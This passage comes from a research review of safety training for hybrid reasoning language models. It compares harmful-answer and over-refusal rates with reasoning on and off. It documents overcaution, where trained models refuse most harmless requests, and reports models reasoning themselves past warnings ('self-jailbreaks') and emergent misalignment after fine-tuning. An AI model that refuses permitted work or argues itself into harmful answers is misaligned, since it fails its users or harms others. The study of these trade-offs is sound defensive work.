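One experiment could test most of these ideas. It would use at least two hybrids that seem to respond differently to reasoning, such as Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-9B, and three matched sets of prompts: openly harmful requests, disguised versions of the same requests, and harmless requests that look similar.

For each prompt, the researchers would save several full traces, cut each one at many points, and generate a large number of answers from every cut. In Qwen3, a trace cut to nothing is the same as the official off setting, so the cuts would run continuously from one mode to the other. A judge would see only the final answers and would score whether each was a refusal and how useful it would be to someone with harmful intentions. The explanations make different predictions:

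| Explanation | Refusals of harmful requests as the trace gets longer | Additional test |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons past a warning | Fall once the justification appears | Deleting the justification and letting the model continue restores refusals, while deleting a random sentence does not |
| Reasoning makes answers more usable | Stay the same | Severity rises, even among requests the model answers in both modes |
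| Reasoning gives time to see through a disguise | Rise, mainly for disguised requests | Refusals of harmless requests do not rise |
| Turning reasoning on changes the model's initial inclination | Change in the first few sentences, then stay level | Editing later parts of the trace has little effect |

A model could show more than one pattern, because it might recognise some disguises and justify answering other requests. The deletion test would be especially useful because it would show how many self-jailbreaks cause a harmful answer.

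Ri and colleagues have already done much of the cutting and resampling for Qwen3-8B. Their study does not include matched open and disguised requests, severity scores, or a newer hybrid model that becomes safer with reasoning.

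## Safety training that covers both modes

Safety training for a hybrid model should reduce harmful answers in both modes without making either mode refuse more harmless requests. The best-documented attempt cut harmful answers by more than half with reasoning on and by roughly 40% to 50% with it off, but refusals of harmless requests rose in both modes.

### Four numbers to watch

In *One Model, Two Modes*, Wang and colleagues judge every answer a twice. J(a) is 1 if the answer is unsafe, and R(a) is 1 if it is a refusal. For each mode m, which is either ON or OFF:

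ASR(m) = share of harmful requests with J(a) = 1

ORR(m) = share of harmless requests with R(a) = 1

ASR is the harmful-answer rate, and ORR is the over-refusal rate. A developer therefore has four numbers to watch: ASR(ON), ASR(OFF), ORR(ON) and ORR(OFF).

Wang and colleagues mostly publish combinations of these. The dual-mode safe rate (DSR) is the share of harmful requests that get a safe answer in both modes. The dual-mode answer rate (DAR) is the share of harmless requests that neither mode refuses. They combine the two with a harmonic mean:

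HM(x, y) = 2xy / (x + y)

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. A model that refuses everything has a DSR of 100% and a DAR of 0%, so its combined score is zero. They also calculate a balance for each mode m, HM(100 − ASR(m), 100 − ORR(m)), and report the lower of the two as the worst-mode balance.

### How joint training works

Their method, DuoAlign, uses reinforcement learning on 4,000 examples: 1,500 harmful requests, 1,500 harmless ones that look suspicious, 700 visual maths problems and 300 general instructions. For the harmful and harmless requests, it works as follows:

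1. The model answers each request four times with reasoning on and four times with it off.
2. A judge model scores the answers. For a harmful request, a safe answer earns 0.6 and an unsafe one −1. For a harmless request, the score favours direct answers and penalises refusals.
3. With reasoning on, the trace gets its own score. A safe answer after an unsafe trace still earns 0.6, but the trace earns −0.4.
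4. The software compares each score with the average for the same mode and divides the difference by the spread of the answer scores across both modes.
5. If the direct answers score better on average, the software also compares the reasoning-mode scores with the direct-mode average.
6. Training makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. It gives more weight to whichever mode is doing worse, and a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

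Training has two stages, each using half of the data. Before each stage, the researchers drop the harmful requests that the current model already answers safely every time.

Step 5 matters when reasoning fails completely. Suppose all four reasoning-mode answers to a harmful request are unsafe and all four direct answers are safe. Every reasoning-mode answer then equals its own mode's average of −1, so step 4 gives zero and the model learns nothing from them. The spread across both modes is 0.8, and step 5 gives each of these answers:

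0.5 × (−1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = −1

Training now makes all four unsafe answers less likely. (The factor 0.5 sets the strength of the comparison, and the example leaves out a small correction.)

### Results in all four numbers

The main results don't list the four separate rates, but they can be calculated from the published figures. For the original Qwen3.5-4B on the harder requests, the DSR was 40.5%, and 4.7% of requests got an unsafe answer only with reasoning off. The remaining requests all got an unsafe answer with reasoning on, so ASR(ON) = 100 − 40.5 − 4.7 ≈ 55%. The over-refusal rates can then be calculated from each mode's balance. The table shows the rates before and after training, and each may be off by about a percentage point.

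| Model | ASR(ON) | ASR(OFF) | ORR(ON) | ORR(OFF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 55% → 25% | 35% → 22% | 4% → 11% | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54% → 21% | 32% → 17% | 2% → 11% | 16% → 21% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 50% → 25% | 36% → 22% | 6% → 16% | 16% → 20% |

Harmful answers became much rarer in both modes, and the gap between the modes shrank from 14–22 points to 3–4. But refusals of harmless requests rose in all six cases, by 7 to 10 points with reasoning on. On a second test of harmless requests, both modes answered at least 99% of the time, so the rate of these refusals depends heavily on how suspicious the requests look.

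The older methods in the comparison either improved safety much less than DuoAlign or made the model much less useful. On Qwen3.5-4B, three of them (ECSO, ETA and SafeGRPO) raised the DSR by only 3 to 6 points, compared with 27 for DuoAlign, though they also lowered the DAR slightly less. VLGuard, which fine-tunes on safe example answers, raised the DSR to 91.7% but lowered the DAR from 86.5% to 3.7%. The resulting model is safe mainly because it refuses nearly everything. It also lost 8 to 11 points on tests of general ability, while DuoAlign left Qwen3.5-4B's scores almost unchanged.

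DuoAlign also made the traces safer without shortening them. The judge rated 26.0% of Qwen3.5-4B's complete outputs (trace and answer together) unsafe, down from 54.6%, and the model's traces on harmless requests became 30% longer. All three models read images as well as text, so the results may not carry over to text-only hybrids.

### Does training one mode help the other?

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B with parts of the method changed or removed.

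| Version | HM(DSR, DAR) | Worst-mode balance | Unsafe complete outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.1 | 61.5 | 54.6% |
| Trained with reasoning on only | 70.2 | 78.3 | 30.2% |
| Both modes, scored independently | 70.6 | 78.4 | 32.6% |
| Both modes, scores pooled | 72.3 | 81.1 | 32.1% |
| Full method without step 5 | 74.7 | 81.8 | 28.1% |
| Full method | 75.2 | 83.0 | 27.0% |

Training only in reasoning mode produced about three quarters of the full method's gain and also improved the direct mode. The direct mode's balance score was 74.4 before training, and both modes scored at least 78.3 afterwards. If direct answers had stayed just as harmful, over-refusal in that mode would have had to fall from about 13% to under 2% to explain the increase. It is much more likely that direct answers also became safer.

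Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that training only the reasoning mode does not secure both modes, but training both modes independently was hardly any better. Most of the remaining gain came from the shared scale and giving more weight to the weaker mode. Step 5, the most distinctive part of the method, added only 0.5 points to the combined score. With 384 harmful requests and one response per mode, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

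These ablations do not include a model trained only with reasoning off, so they do not show whether safety training transfers from direct answers to reasoning.

Harmful training does transfer from direct-answer mode to reasoning mode. In *Thought Crime* (2025), researchers fine-tuned hybrid models on harmful data with reasoning off, and the models also misbehaved with reasoning on. They did so even on requests unrelated to the training data, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

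A single misalignment score may hide differences in how models misbehave. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open-weight models, using 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. A single score could also hide such differences between a model's reasoning and direct-answer modes, so comparisons of the two should report each kind of misbehaviour separately.

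### How a fine-tune can damage an untested mode

Most people who fine-tune open-weight models have a narrow purpose, such as answering customers' questions about one product. Their examples usually contain no reasoning traces, so they train with reasoning off. This training measures only the direct answers. A change that improves them can also weaken refusals in reasoning mode, and a developer who tests only direct answers will not notice.

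Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the data is harmless, according to earlier work cited in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies the same risk with 10,000 ordinary reasoning examples. A keyword search flagged only 1.5% of them, nearly all because they mentioned the poison ricin in a scientific context.

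Fine-tuning can improve a model's performance in one mode and worsen it in the other. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) examined an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been fine-tuned to detect unsafe content. With false alarms limited to 1%, fine-tuning raised the share of unsafe content the model caught with reasoning off to 40.0%, but lowered the share it caught with reasoning on to 13.8%. This was a classification task, so the result does not show that fine-tuning would affect refusals in the same way.

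A fine-tune may also remove the reasoning mode without anyone noticing. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* fine-tuned four reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B, on chemistry answers without reasoning traces. The models often stopped writing complete traces but still gave plausible answers, so a test that scored only the answers could miss the change. A safety test run with reasoning on would then partly measure direct answers. Excluding the missing trace from the training loss prevented much of the damage.

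Researchers can have good reasons to test only one mode. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), a study of harmful fine-tuning, turned off Qwen3's reasoning in both training and testing to make it comparable with models that do not reason, so its results don't show how the same weights behave with reasoning on.

### Safety examples with traces

Several methods fine-tune a model on examples that contain a reasoning trace about whether a request is harmful, followed by an answer or a refusal. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), for instance, used DeepSeek-R1 to write some of the examples, instructing it to look for risks and refuse clearly when they were obvious.

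The methods differ mainly in where the traces come from. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), SafeChain uses long traces from a stronger model, while STAR-1 uses a small, carefully filtered set. ThinkSafe has the model write its own traces with an added instruction to refuse, then keeps those that pass a safety filter. Mao and colleagues correct only the parts of a trace that argue for answering a harmful request. In one version, the faulty reasoning stays in the example, but the model trains only on the self-check that follows it and on the safe answer.

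Their method lowered Qwen3-32B's average harmful-answer rate on five tests from 39.8% to 6.1%, while its average score on reasoning tests fell by less than a point. STAR-1 lowered the harmful-answer rate to 14.9%, but the reasoning average fell by almost nine points. The comparison does not separate the two modes or measure over-refusal, so it covers at most one of the four numbers.

Ri and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, complied with harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. The last column gives Youden's J, which is the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless requests refused.

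| Method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 7.1 |
| SafePath cue, no training | 68.2% | 13.5% | 18.3 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 13.5 |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 15.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 24.5 |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 30.3 |
| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 0.9 |

Every method in the table made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Ri and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly trade one error for the other. That describes STAIR well, but RAPO and ThinkSafe increased refusals of harmful requests by much more than refusals of harmless ones. This doesn't prove that they improved the model's judgement, because a model that refuses almost nothing has a low J however well it can tell requests apart. The results also vary between models. STAR-1 raised the share of harmful requests that GPT-OSS-20B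 answered from 26.5% to 71.7%.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a much better result for its own method on Qwen3-8B. The model's average safety score, for which lower is better, fell from 19.57% to 4.50%. This score averages three harmful-answer rates and one over-refusal rate, so over-refusal was at most 18%, compared with 44.6% in the tests by Ri and colleagues. Their harmless prompts were probably harder to tell from harmful ones.

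Giving over-refusal only a quarter of the weight can also make a poor trade-off look good. If a method lowers each harmful-answer rate by 20 points and raises over-refusal by 40, the average still improves by 5 points.

### Short cues at the start of a trace

Another remedy, which takes less compute, is to start the reasoning trace with a sentence about safety. SafePath uses "Let's think about safety first" and leaves the rest of the trace to the model. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) started the trace with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" and raised refusals of unsafe requests by over 40% in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the first sentence can determine whether such models refuse. GPT-OSS-20B reached its decision more gradually, so an opening sentence may work less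 well on that model.

A cue placed in the reasoning trace covers only one of a hybrid model's two modes, because there is no trace when reasoning is off. A developer could put the cue in the empty think block, but the block would then no longer match the pattern the model learned as the signal to answer directly. Fine-tuning the model to write the cue itself might also change its direct answers, since both modes share the same weights, but only a test with reasoning off could show whether it helped.

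### Rewards in both modes

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in both modes of the text-only hybrid Qwen3-4B. The Qwen team took harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, generated eight responses to each, and dropped prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. This left 13,700 training examples with reasoning on and 6,700 with it off.

The team compared two rewards. The safety-only reward gives 1 point if Qwen3Guard, Qwen's safety classifier, rates both the trace and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The mixed reward uses a helpfulness score but caps it at −10 for unsafe responses and −5 for refusals. A refusal therefore scores higher than an unsafe response but lower than a safe, helpful one.

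| Qwen3-4B | Safe, WildGuard judge | Safe, Qwen3-235B judge | Refusals | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off, original | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 41.7 |
| Reasoning off, safety-only reward | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 42.0 |
| Reasoning off, mixed reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 40.8 |
| Reasoning on, original | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% | 55.9 |
| Reasoning on, safety-only reward | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 53.1 |
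| Reasoning on, mixed reward | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% | 51.2 |

With the safety-only reward, the model learned to refuse almost everything. The mixed reward made both modes much safer without increasing refusals, but it lowered the GPQA score with reasoning on by 4.7 points. The measured share of answers that were still harmful was about 2% to 3% with WildGuard as the judge and 14% to 17% with Qwen3-235B.

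The refusal column may not measure over-refusal. The test set has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, and the report does not specify which of them the refusal rate covers. If it covers all 2,210, the model trained with the safety-only reward must have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts with reasoning off. For the model trained with the mixed reward, a rate of 5% or 6% would mean it mostly responds to harmful requests with something safe instead of a plain refusal. It could still be refusing many of the 210 harmless prompts, because they make up less than a tenth of the total.

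Qwen's experiment provides the best evidence that a text-only hybrid can become safer in both modes at once. It does not include a version trained in only one mode, so it cannot show whether training in both was necessary.

### The price in over-refusal

The clearest example of safety training making a model refuse more harmless prompts comes from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is not a hybrid because DeepSeek trained it only to reason. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, found that the original model refused 1.6% of harmless prompts from XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal. The version trained with SafePath refused 41.2%, and the version trained with STAR-1 refused 36.4%.

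The extra refusals did bring some protection. Both trained versions avoided fulfilling any harmful request that appeared in full, compared with 72% for the original. When the model had to piece the request together from fragments, SafePath gave unsafe responses 18% of the time and STAR-1 45%.

This result cannot show what either method would do to a hybrid's direct mode, but the rise from 6.0% to 45.5% for STAR-1 on Qwen3-8B suggests that a hybrid's reasoning mode can be harmed as much. The increase is not always so large. In *STAR-S* (2026), RealSafe-R1, another method that trains on safety traces, raised over-refusal in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 12.9% to 21.7%. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* trains the model to make its safety decision before the trace begins. It reports a better balance than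 two earlier methods, but still noticeable over-refusal in some models.

Some safety studies don't measure whether training makes a model refuse more harmless requests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reduced unsafe responses in VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, from 15.4% to 9.9% using only 30 training prompts, half of them harmless. The model's score on 200 maths problems barely changed. But the study has no proper over-refusal test, as its researchers acknowledge, so some of the improvement could come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

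### A release rule

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a hybrid to fix its reasoning mode and tests it on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each mode.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ASR(ON) | 30% | 10% |
| ASR(OFF) | 12% | 18% |
| Average harmful-answer rate | 21% | 14% |
| ORR(ON) | 5% | 5% |
| ORR(OFF) | 8% | 8% |

The fix lowers the average harmful-answer rate by a third and does not change over-refusal, but the direct mode now gives harmful answers 50% more often than before. Anyone who wants such an answer can turn reasoning off.

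The following rule would catch the problem: *release the new version only if each of the four numbers is below a ceiling set before the test, and the 95% interval for its change rules out an increase of more than two percentage points.*

In the example, suppose that 45 requests got a harmful direct answer only after the fix and 15 only before it. The paired calculation gives an increase of 6 percentage points, with a margin of about 3. The true increase could be as large as about 9 points, so the new version fails. The ceilings are also needed because without them, a mode that was already dangerous could pass by staying the same.

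The test needs enough requests for a good model to pass. If 5% of the decisions change, with equal numbers changing in each direction, it takes about 480 requests of each kind to reduce the margin of error to two percentage points.

Wang and colleagues found that AdaShield, a method that adds a protective prompt without any training, improved Qwen3.5-9B's balance by 11.6 points with reasoning on but lowered it by 27 points with reasoning off. A test of only one mode would have missed this difference. The share of harmless requests that both modes answered dropped from 83.9% to 32.2%.

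The rule would also block DuoAlign, because over-refusal rose by 7 to 10 points with reasoning on. A developer might reasonably accept that increase in return for halving the harmful answers. They should then set a higher tolerance for over-refusal before the test and publish it, so that users know about the tradeoff.

Anyone who publishes a fine-tuned open-weight model should run the same test, including for a mode they do not plan to offer, because people who download the model can turn that mode back on by changing the chat template.
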